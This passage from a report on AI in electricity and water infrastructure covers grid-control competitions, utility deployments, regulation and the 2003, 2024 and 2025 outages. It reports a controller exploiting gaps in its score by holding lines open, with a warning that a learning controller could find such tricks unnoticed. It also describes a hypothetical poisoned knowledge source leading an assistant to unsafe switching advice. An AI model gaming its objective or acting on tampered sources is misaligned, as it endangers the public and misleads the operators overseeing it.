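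Researchers restrict these agents tightly. Tecla, a technology vendor, describes a benchmark developed with researchers affiliated with PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. The agent can change only a fixed set of parameters and run a limited number of simulations, and it cannot edit some files. These limits keep a mistaken agent from changing the grid model to fit its answer.

Language models also reach the grid less visibly, as coding tools. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to help write their controller's code, though neither model takes part in the controller's decisions.

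### A cold week in Europe

AI can also help a grid from the customers' side. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested several applications of AI in PyPSA, an open-source model of power systems. A RAND article gives the results for one very cold week in Europe, when the grid struggled to meet homes' demand for heat.

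The most successful application was load reduction, which automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. It more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Load shifting, which delays tasks such as laundry until power is cheaper, hardly changed prices but raised reserves and smoothed sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

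van Soest and colleagues think their method may have missed benefits on the utility's side of the meter. They also found that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security across the board. The gains presumably depend on the building software working as intended through the whole week. A company that can turn down the heating in thousands of buildings at once also holds the kind of control over demand that the simulated botnets exploited.

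### Rewards with gaps and weeks unlike the training

A controller designed to maximize a score may sacrifice anything the score omits. In the 2026 competition, the opponent program cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one of those lines disconnected in each region. Across the 764 practice runs, the number of attacks that went ahead fell from 2,378 to 62, and 27 more simulated weeks ran to completion.

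As the researchers acknowledge, this would be a bad idea on a real grid. Three lines would stand idle, leaving the network with less redundancy, and a real attacker could pick another target. The researchers designed the trick deliberately, but a learning controller maximising the same score could find it by trial and error, and its operators would see only that the score had improved.

A controller can also miss a danger that its objective leaves out. Some of the practice runs failed because the generators had no room left to reduce their output. In those runs, the generators could lower their combined output by a median of only 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. The heaviest line loading looked no different, so a controller that monitored only the lines would have had no warning. The team added a rule to preserve room for reductions, but its benefit was too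 small to confirm.

A related failure occurs in conditions that were absent from the training data. A neural network trained without any windless January weeks will still produce an action for one, and nothing in the output marks that action as a guess. The competition gives a small measured example, although it involves a tuned setting rather than a neural network. The organisers allowed controllers to retrain on new data, so the team had its controller choose again which three lines to hold open. The new choice scored 16.5 points higher than the old one on ten training scenarios, but 0.78 points higher on 208 unseen weeks, which is within the noise.

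The controller's forecasts also omit the opponent's surprise outages, though they include planned ones, so in most cases the controller reacts to the sudden loss of a line only after it happens.

### False statements and false readings

A language model can state something false fluently and confidently. Power-flow software catches some of these errors, such as an agent's wrong prediction that opening a line will relieve its neighbour, but it cannot correct a false input. If the agent takes the limit of the 100 MW line to be 120 MW, perhaps from an old manual, the software will correctly calculate a flow of 110 MW and the agent will report that the line is safe.

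*SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case at a transmission company. An AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and somebody has tampered with one of these sources. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays the recovery. An outdated note would have the same effect without any tampering.

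Longer tasks are riskier because an agent builds each step on the last. If every step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 50-step task would be free of error only about 61 per cent of the time. That figure is calculated rather than measured, and a good agent will catch some of its own mistakes. Al-Refai and colleagues find no standard way to test whether such agents are trustworthy, in power systems or in the other fields they reviewed. They want developers to measure tool use and rule-following directly, because an agent can complete a task while breaking rules. Until developers do so, there is no agreed error rate for a language model running the grid.

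Bad sensor data affects both kinds of AI. If a sensor sticks at 80 per cent of a line's limit while the true load climbs to 105 per cent, a controller detects no overload, and every simulation it runs starts from the wrong state. Zografopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter of their report to inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misjudge them. They also describe a defence for price forecasting that predicts a range of values and treats anything outside it as a possible sign of corrupted data. The same check would miss a stuck sensor whose reading stayed within the range.

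In the 2026 competition, a fault accidentally tested how a controller performs with outdated information. On the organisers' computers, the controller estimated how power shifts between lines from a copy of the grid that never changed, so its estimates no longer matched the network after the first switching action. It still completed 189 of 208 weeks, probably because it tested most proposals in a full simulation based on current readings before acting. Those readings were accurate, and a controller with false readings would have had no reliable data to check its proposals against. Nobody has measured how many of the 19 failures the fault caused.

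### Many AI operators on one grid

Even systems that work correctly can do harm by reacting to each other. If a thousand batteries run the same software and receive the same low price, they all start charging together and create a peak. Darius and colleagues include this herding among their scenarios for a smart grid, along with trading programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement to do so. They worked out both scenarios but have no measurements to support them.

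RAND has simulated something close to it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game-theory model with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which are companies that manage consumption for groups of customers, decide how much to use. The outcome for everyone together is:

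welfare = benefit to consumers − cost of generation − λ × |generation − consumption − losses|

The vertical bars mean the size of the mismatch regardless of direction, and λ is large, so an imbalance carries a large penalty. Players take turns at random. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), where T sets how strongly the player favours the best option. If T × payoff is 5 lower for one action than for another, the player picks the worse action about 1/148 as often.

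The researchers gave some players one of four advantages to represent AI: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer lost connections, or a stronger tendency to pick the best option. They varied the number of AI players of each kind from one to twelve and ran each combination 50 times, with 1,000 turns per run.

Only the wider choice of actions did harm. With few AI players, the runs ended at an average of about −15,000 on the model's scale, close to the best possible value, which is near zero. As AI players became more common, more runs fell towards a stable state around −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original game, no run that reached this state recovered. They plotted the runs but did not count how many fell, so the result shows how far runs fell but not how likely a fall was. They also describe the best-performing mixture once as three AI players of each kind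 and once as six, so the tipping point is unclear.

They attribute this to the size of the mistakes. Players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one, so their mistakes were small and the next player could correct them. An AI player could choose any action, and its rare mistakes could create an imbalance too large for the next player to repair. That player might then make a bad choice too. Players without AI slowed this chain of mistakes. Limiting everyone to small moves made the game stable, but with a poor result of about −970,000.

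RAND's article differs from the working paper. The article describes thousands of simulations of a working power grid, in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The working paper models the grid as a set of payoff equations, with no lines to overload and no cascades, and its players without AI steadied the system. The set-up described in the paper implies a total of about 1,400 runs across the four advantages.

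The model also contains no trained controller or language model. Its "AI" has more options but the same tendency to choose badly now and then. Real software might have more options and also choose more reliably, but the researchers changed one ability at a time, so their main runs do not settle what would happen if both changed together. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the original game, and they call for tests with other algorithms. Their modest practical advice still seems sound. They recommend keeping people in oversight and limiting how far an AI system can move the grid in one step.

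### From the simulator to the control room

Researchers can use a simulator to compare two controllers in the same storm, or one controller with and without a particular component, hundreds of times and at no risk to anyone. They can also check whether the software is fast enough. In the 2026 competition, which allowed five minutes for each step, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds and its slowest in 10.2 seconds.

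Those five-minute steps also leave out the most dangerous moments, the seconds after a fault when inertia, governors and automatic load shedding act. Completing a week in this test is therefore weak evidence that the frequency would have held. The results also come from one network and one pattern of attack, and the researchers want trials on others.

The tests also leave out human operators, who might override a good action, accept a bad one or lose the habit of running the grid by hand. Thapa and colleagues describe a broader mismatch between research and practice. Research on AI security tends to assume that models can be inspected and tests can run offline, while utilities have to keep old equipment running around the clock with vendor software they cannot inspect. Grid operators have so far begun with narrower uses of AI, such as monitoring lines and isolating faults. For more ambitious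 uses, van Soest and colleagues want regulators to set up environments where companies can test AI applications before deploying them on the grid.

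## What utilities let AI do today

Utilities have given AI much less authority over real systems than competition controllers have in simulators. Most of the uses they describe in public are forecasting, planning and inspection, in which software produces a number or a list and a person acts on it. Projects that would let AI propose switching operations on a live grid are still research. Any uses that utilities have not described are harder to establish, and officials in two American states started asking about them in autumn 2026.

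### Forecasts and planning studies

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use a Google weather model to help forecast electricity demand. Its finance chief told reporters that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can put the demand forecast off by about 100 MW, and that emergency power to cover the gap can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or about $1 per kilowatt-hour. She expects the new model to save millions of dollars a year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, but the utility is still introducing it. The model influences how much power the utility arranges in advance but operates no equipment, and the utility says that people will remain responsible for managing the risk.

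Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, uses AI agents to prepare interconnection studies. Before a power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether it would overload lines or upset the voltage. The agents, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs, gather the data and start the simulations, while conventional physics software does the calculations. T&D World reports that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours, but the figure comes from AWS, which sells the service. Duke itself claims less, saying that its engineers lead the work and make all final decisions, and that the agents leave them more time for review.

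More than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to American grids at the end of 2025, and AWS says there are too few qualified engineers to keep up with the demand for such studies. These engineers also have to check what the agents produce, so a faster agent helps only if the checking keeps pace.

Portland General Electric, in Oregon, said in October 2025 that a planning tool from the start-up GridCARE had freed more than 80 MW for data centres to connect in 2026. The tool searches for hours when existing lines have room, and the plan relies on batteries and on-site generators for the few days when they don't. National Grid adopted the tool for New York in March 2026. The two companies project that it could cut the wait for a connection from several years to as little as six months. If a study like this overestimated the grid's spare capacity, the mistake would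 stay hidden until a peak day.

### Advice that a person acts on

Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive in September 2026 that it uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers and to improve its inspections and maps. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on the vegetation it has to manage. In both cases the software flags places for staff to check, and they can ignore its output.

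In a personal opinion piece for Utility Dive in May 2026, Dominion Energy engineer Sean Burri writes that engineers may disregard a model's prediction that a power cut will last 45 minutes rather than 60 if they cannot see the reasons for it. He adds that many utilities run supervisory control systems designed decades ago, which cannot handle the fast data streams that modern analysis needs. This may partly explain why so much utility AI works on planning files and photographs instead of live controls.

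AI tools that advise control-room operators are still being tested. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with AWS to test such tools in its own Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center. The tests will cover events such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. The tools are "neuro-symbolic", meaning that they combine a model that learns patterns with explicit knowledge, in this case of the physics of electricity. Researchers hope this will reduce the false statements that language models make. AZoM, a science news site, describes the plans but reports no results.

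One of the laboratory's researchers argues that operators need such tools because data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, faster than a person can react. But a tool that only advises cannot solve that problem, because the operator still has to read the advice. Either protective relays and other automatic controls handle changes that fast, or someone eventually lets the AI act alone.

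### Switching after an operator approves

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up science with AI. Several of the 278 research projects that the Energy Department announced under it in July 2026 concern running the grid. In the one closest to a control room, Siemens Energy is working with the Orlando Utilities Commission in Florida, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Virginia on topology control, which reroutes power by switching, as the competition controllers do.

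The software would assess the state of the grid, generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. Operators would review each recommendation before anyone acted on it. For now the partners are building an open-source prototype to compare with traditional power-flow methods. POWER, a trade magazine, notes that nearly every award on the list is a "Phase I" project, which tests whether an idea deserves more money.

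The right to approve options proposed by software can give an operator less control than it seems to. The operator can reject a bad option, but will have trouble noticing that the software left out a good one, especially with only minutes to decide.

Other grid awards went to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for an "agentic" system for local distribution networks, and to university work on hostile interference with grid AI. In a speech at the same event, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that AI models trained on grid data could finish connection studies in minutes, up to a thousand times faster than now. He was describing his own teams' models, and faster planning studies would not give AI any control over a live grid.

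### Acting within limits agreed in advance

AI comes closest to acting without case-by-case approval on the customer's side of the meter. Emerald AI sells software that reduces a data centre's power use when the utility asks, for example by pausing the training of an AI model or sending users' requests to another region. In March 2026 the company reported that an Oregon data centre had cut its power use by 20 per cent in response to signals from Portland General Electric during simulated weather emergencies. In a British test, the software cut the power used for AI computing by more than a third in under a minute, which leaves little time for a person to approve each step.

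People set the limits beforehand. The utility defines the largest cut it may ask for, the notice it must give, and how often and how long each cut may last. The data centre sets a floor that protects its essential work. Emerald AI says that utilities keep full authority over when to call for a cut, and that its software does not directly control either side's operations.

Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility that supplies 58 data centres, is preparing to pilot the same software but wants a stronger override. Its chief operating officer says full control of the breaker that connects the data centre is "non-negotiable" for customers who want a faster connection and extra capacity. EPRI warns that data centres find this hard to accept, and that instantly disconnecting a very large one would also cause problems. The effect on the grid would be similar to that of many hijacked appliances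 switching off at once.

Santee Cooper also plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own, but it declined to tell reporters which ones. The announcement was mostly about financial forecasting, so the processes may be office tasks.

| Use | Stage | What the AI may change | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting at Santee Cooper (September 2026) | Being introduced | The forecast that staff plan from | The utility's staff |
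| Connection studies at Duke Energy (2026) | In use | Study data and simulation runs | Duke's engineers |
| Equipment inspection at Con Edison (September 2026) | In use | The list of places to check | The utility's staff |
| Control-room support at Pacific Northwest (2026) | Research | Nothing on a live grid | The researchers and test operators |
| Switching advice for Orlando (July 2026) | Research | Nothing until an operator approves | Control-room operators |
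| Power cuts at an Oregon data centre (March 2026) | Trial | The centre's power use, within agreed limits | The utility and the data centre |

### Four tasks in water

There is less public information about AI in water systems than in electricity. When New York's regulators opened their inquiry, all their examples came from electricity, although the inquiry also covers water companies. How serious an AI mistake is in a water system depends on the AI's task and whether it only advises or also changes settings.

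Leak detection needs the least authority, because the model only flags possible leaks and doesn't operate any valves. Customers use little water at 3 a.m., so the flow into a district should fall to a low and steady level. Suppose a district that normally takes 4 cubic metres an hour at that time starts taking 7 every night. The extra 3 are probably from a leak, which would lose about 72 cubic metres a day. A model can learn each district's usual pattern, allow for weather and holidays, and flag the change sooner than a person scanning charts. A crew then goes to look. If the model is wrong, the crew makes an unnecessary trip or a leak continues to waste water.

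Pump-scheduling software forecasts the next day's demand and chooses when to fill the tanks, preferably while electricity is cheap. Running a 100-kilowatt pump for ten hours a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 20 saves $100 a day. The software can send the schedule to an operator or write the new set points directly into the SCADA system. A program that minimises cost may let a tank run low just before the price drops, which leaves less water for a fire or a pump failure. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum level in the PLC that the scheduling software has no permission to change.

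Sewage works blow air through wastewater to keep alive the bacteria that clean it. This aeration usually uses a large share of the site's electricity. An ordinary controller holds the dissolved oxygen at a fixed value, such as 2 milligrams per litre, by speeding up or slowing down the blowers. AI can predict the strength of the incoming sewage and raise or lower that value ahead of time. If the bacteria get too little air for too long, ammonia passes through to the river. Staff can overrule the AI by returning to the fixed value, provided they notice the problem and the old controller still works.

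Chemical dosing carries the most direct risk to people. Treatment works add a coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together so filters can catch it. The right dose changes with the cloudiness, temperature and acidity of the river water, and staff traditionally find it by testing several doses in separate jars. A model can estimate the dose continuously from sensor readings. If it only recommends a dose, a chemist can compare it with a jar test. If it sets the pump directly, a dirty sensor can lead to a wrong dose within minutes, so the works needs a hard limit on the pump and a separate instrument downstream. Local safeguards can also fail, as one did in the fluoride release in Sandy, Utah.

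### New York's inventory and the missing records

New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days. Utilities must list every use of AI and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with common standards for governing AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the order an audit, though so far the commission is requesting information and has not found that anything is unsafe. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the country and will use the answers to decide what rules are needed.

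The commission defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that forecasts the weather and a program that opens valves both fit this definition. Readers will therefore learn little from the inventories about what AI controls unless utilities also state what each system is allowed to change.

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October 2026, seeking details of each system, including the level of human oversight. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office knows utilities use AI but says the extent is not public. The request covers electric, gas and water systems and cites statements by two power companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI tools, according to Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility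 Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026).

Even a complete inventory would not show investigators what a system did on a particular day. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one expert's judgement rather than a research finding.

A broader survey had similar results. Netwrix questioned 2,317 security professionals in 60 industries, and about three-quarters of their organisations did not fully oversee what their AI tools' accounts were doing. The survey was not specific to utilities, and Netwrix has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity security.

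Such records matter most after a failure. If an operator opens the wrong breaker on an AI system's advice, investigators need the sensor readings the system received, the model version, its recommendation and the operator's response. Without these, they cannot tell whether a bad sensor, a bad model or a hasty approval caused the mistake, so it may happen again.

### What the joint principles ask for

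In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with security agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued voluntary principles that address this gap. The agencies ask operators to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and give it an identity in the logs that no person or ordinary machine shares. WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, passed the principles on to its members a day later in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

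The advice has four principles: understand AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and a safe way to fail. The second includes checking whether an established tool would already do the job. The agencies give the example of a fictional plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before buying anything, the plant writes down its criteria for success, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare.

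The agencies also want operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones will produce about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Staff who find that about five in six alarms are false may stop checking them.

When AI changes control settings, the principles recommend requiring a person to step in at certain points, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor. Operators should first test the system away from live equipment and decide in advance how poor its output must become before the plant reverts to non-AI control. They should also ask suppliers to disclose any AI in a product, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. A small water utility may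 lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and the document does not oblige suppliers to agree.

### What the EU will require by law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns some of the same ideas into legal duties. It classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and security, and design the system so that it records events automatically and a person can override or stop it. Utilities that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

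Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes AI used only for cybersecurity. The category would include an AI alarm for chemical overdoses but normally not a demand forecast. A model that sets the everyday chemical dose is harder to classify. The plant needs dosing to function, which suggests the model is not a safety component, but the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health.

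These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including this one. Until then, a European water company that lets AI set its chlorine dose must still meet drinking-water and security law, but not the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

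### Gartner's forecast of an AI shutdown

Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It expects the cause to be an ordinary mistake, such as a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point, rather than an attack. In its example, a model on a power grid misclassifies a change in demand as instability and cuts off whole regions unnecessarily.

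Gartner supports this by arguing that even developers cannot always predict what a small change in settings will do to a complex model, so a harmless-looking edit could have a large effect. Its announcement offers no probability, data or earlier case. The mechanism is plausible, and AI operators have made comparable errors in simulations, but it requires a model that can cut off customers before anyone intervenes. None of the power deployments described above gives a model that authority over a utility's own grid.

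Gartner also says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. Governors, load-shedding relays and automatic generation control can do this without machine learning. If Gartner counts these as AI, its forecast could come true much more easily, because a wrong setting in an ordinary relay would count. If it means systems that learn from data, the forecast depends on utilities giving them more control within about two years. Under either definition, utilities would benefit from Gartner's advice to give authorised operators a secure override, test every change on a detailed simulation of the plant, and keep a way to undo it.

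## Automatic systems that caused or spread outages

Automatic equipment far simpler than AI has already contributed to blackouts affecting tens of millions of people, with no intruder involved. Official investigators have reconstructed three such disturbances in detail: a 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, a sudden loss of demand in Virginia in 2024, and a 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. None is a case of AI control, and investigators did not name AI as a cause of any of them.

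These outages are still relevant to AI, within limits. In 2003, a program that operators relied on to sort alarms stopped working without warning. An AI adviser could fail in the same way, but the alarm program didn't recommend actions. In 2024, many data centres followed similar fixed rules at the same moment. Copies of one AI model might also act together, though an engineer can read a fixed rule and work out when it will trigger, which is much harder with a learned model. In 2025, a chain of automatic disconnections finished before anyone could intervene. That is a reason to doubt that a person can approve every step in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether AI would have done better or worse.

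### Ohio, 2003: operators without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, across eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, where the control room's alarm program failed that afternoon.

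An alarm program scans thousands of readings for the few that need attention, such as one showing that a line has just disconnected. FirstEnergy's alarm program produced its last valid alarm at 14:14. The Register (2004) reported that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once, and the corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop. Finding the error took weeks of searching through millions of lines of code.

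Unprocessed readings piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The servers had automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that its programs were running. They didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

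Three major lines serving the Cleveland area touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators found no record of it and did not pursue the matter. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. Staff at a nuclear power station reported voltage spikes. No operator told the IT staff until 15:42 that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating.

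The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings throughout, and operators could have checked them screen by screen if they had known the alarms had failed. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. Some of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid value, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It used a state estimator, a program that fits raw readings to a model of the grid so that other software can test whether the next failure would overload anything. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one disconnected line. An analyst corrected this but forgot to set the program to run automatically every five minutes again before going to lunch. When staff turned the automatic runs back on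 at about 14:40, the estimator failed because it lacked the status of another line, in a neighbouring coordinator's area. MISO's tools were fully automatic again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

Cutting off 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented that spread, according to the task force's modelling. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this, and nobody ordered it. It may already have been too late by about 15:46, when staff had begun to realise how serious the situation was.

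At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis-Star, because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Relays on many other lines responded to overloads in the same way, which spread the blackout faster and further. Within about six minutes, parts of the north-eastern grid had split into separate islands. Operators had had more than an hour and a half to notice the problem before Sammis-Star disconnected, but they had almost no time to act afterwards.

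NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and holds the people and organisations involved responsible, with good reason. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. But the software's design also mattered, because a backup that inherits the fault of the system it replaces gives little protection. The same would apply to a backup AI running the same model on the same data.

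### Virginia, 2024: data centres that left together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, a common practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

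Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the grid voltage dips. Many of the battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. However, some data centres also count the dips, and three within a minute will typically switch the whole site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

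In the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this kind of setting "3 strikes you're out". It makes sense for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. The line's reconnection schedule was also reasonable. The problem came from combining the two and having many similar sites in one area.

The data centres switched to their own backup supplies, so there was no blackout. The loss of demand pushed the grid's frequency up to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage to 7 per cent above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous but worried about the precedent, because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not of so much demand.

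According to PJM, the same part of Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand again in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the largest such loss PJM has had. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure put one line out of service, and the protective equipment cleared the fault correctly. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. These figures are preliminary, which is probably why they add up to slightly more than the total. PJM restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, well under the 30 that the rules allow.

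The second wave is more worrying because the first group's response caused the disturbance that triggered it. Darius and colleagues imagined similar herding among AI-controlled batteries, but simple voltage settings were enough to cause it at the Virginia data centres. Some of the centres may have been running AI models, but fixed rules in their power equipment determined when they left the grid.

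NERC (2026) has reviewed cryptocurrency mines that, like data centres, cut their demand during voltage dips even when the grid's protection had worked normally. PJM's staff compare both with wind and solar inverters, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their settings were similarly sensitive. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for the inverters in 2019.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concludes that NERC must act now on large computing loads, which its reliability standards don't yet cover. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for them. The first set is due by the end of 2026 but will not require data centres to stay connected through a brief dip. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

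### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse in 27 seconds

On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30 p.m., the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Digital Substation reports that both countries lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Excessive voltage caused the blackout, the first of its kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

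Voltage rises when a grid has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Long lines add reactive power when they carry little current. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was swinging low. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected when the voltage began its final climb at 12:32.

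Many Spanish wind and solar plants made the voltage rise faster because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW. So when large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, before the disconnections began, they absorbed less reactive power just when more absorption was needed.

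| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces, producing 928 MW, began to disconnect. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. |
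| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected. |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage for the others. The rules left little margin for that rise. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some were set to disconnect below the required limit, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Data from two manufacturers also show that rooftop solar systems switched off as the voltage rose. These systems were too small for grid operators to monitor or control.

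Part of this account is inference. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that overvoltage protection explains some of the disconnections, but the expert panel could not establish the cause of most of them.

Automatic load shedding worked as intended but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, while the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbs some reactive power. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, published by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

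Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had blamed generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required, and maintained that its own reactors had operated correctly. The panel agreed that some conventional generators had fallen short, but it also listed the slow manual switching of reactors among the causes. A report published by EPRI found that automatic switching of such devices was not widespread in Spain. The two explanations are compatible, because reactors that work correctly can still be too slow if a person has to decide when to switch each one.

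For the same reason, the panel recommends more automation in one area, the switching of reactors. According to a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, while Europe's system for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30. A simple controller beside each reactor, acting on its own voltage reading, could have responded within those 16 seconds.

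### What disconnection would have changed

Cutting the control systems' network links would not have removed the cause of any of these events. As with the fluoride release in Sandy, the faults were in equipment and settings that isolation does not change. Cutting the links could also have made two of the events harder to handle.

| Event | Effect of disconnection on the cause | Effect on the response |
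|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | None, because the error was in the utility's own software | Worse if it had stopped data reaching neighbouring operators |
| Virginia, 2024 | None, because data centres reacted to the voltage of their own supply | Little, if operators kept their links to substations |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | None, because local protection disconnected the plants | Worse if staff had lost the links they used to restore power |

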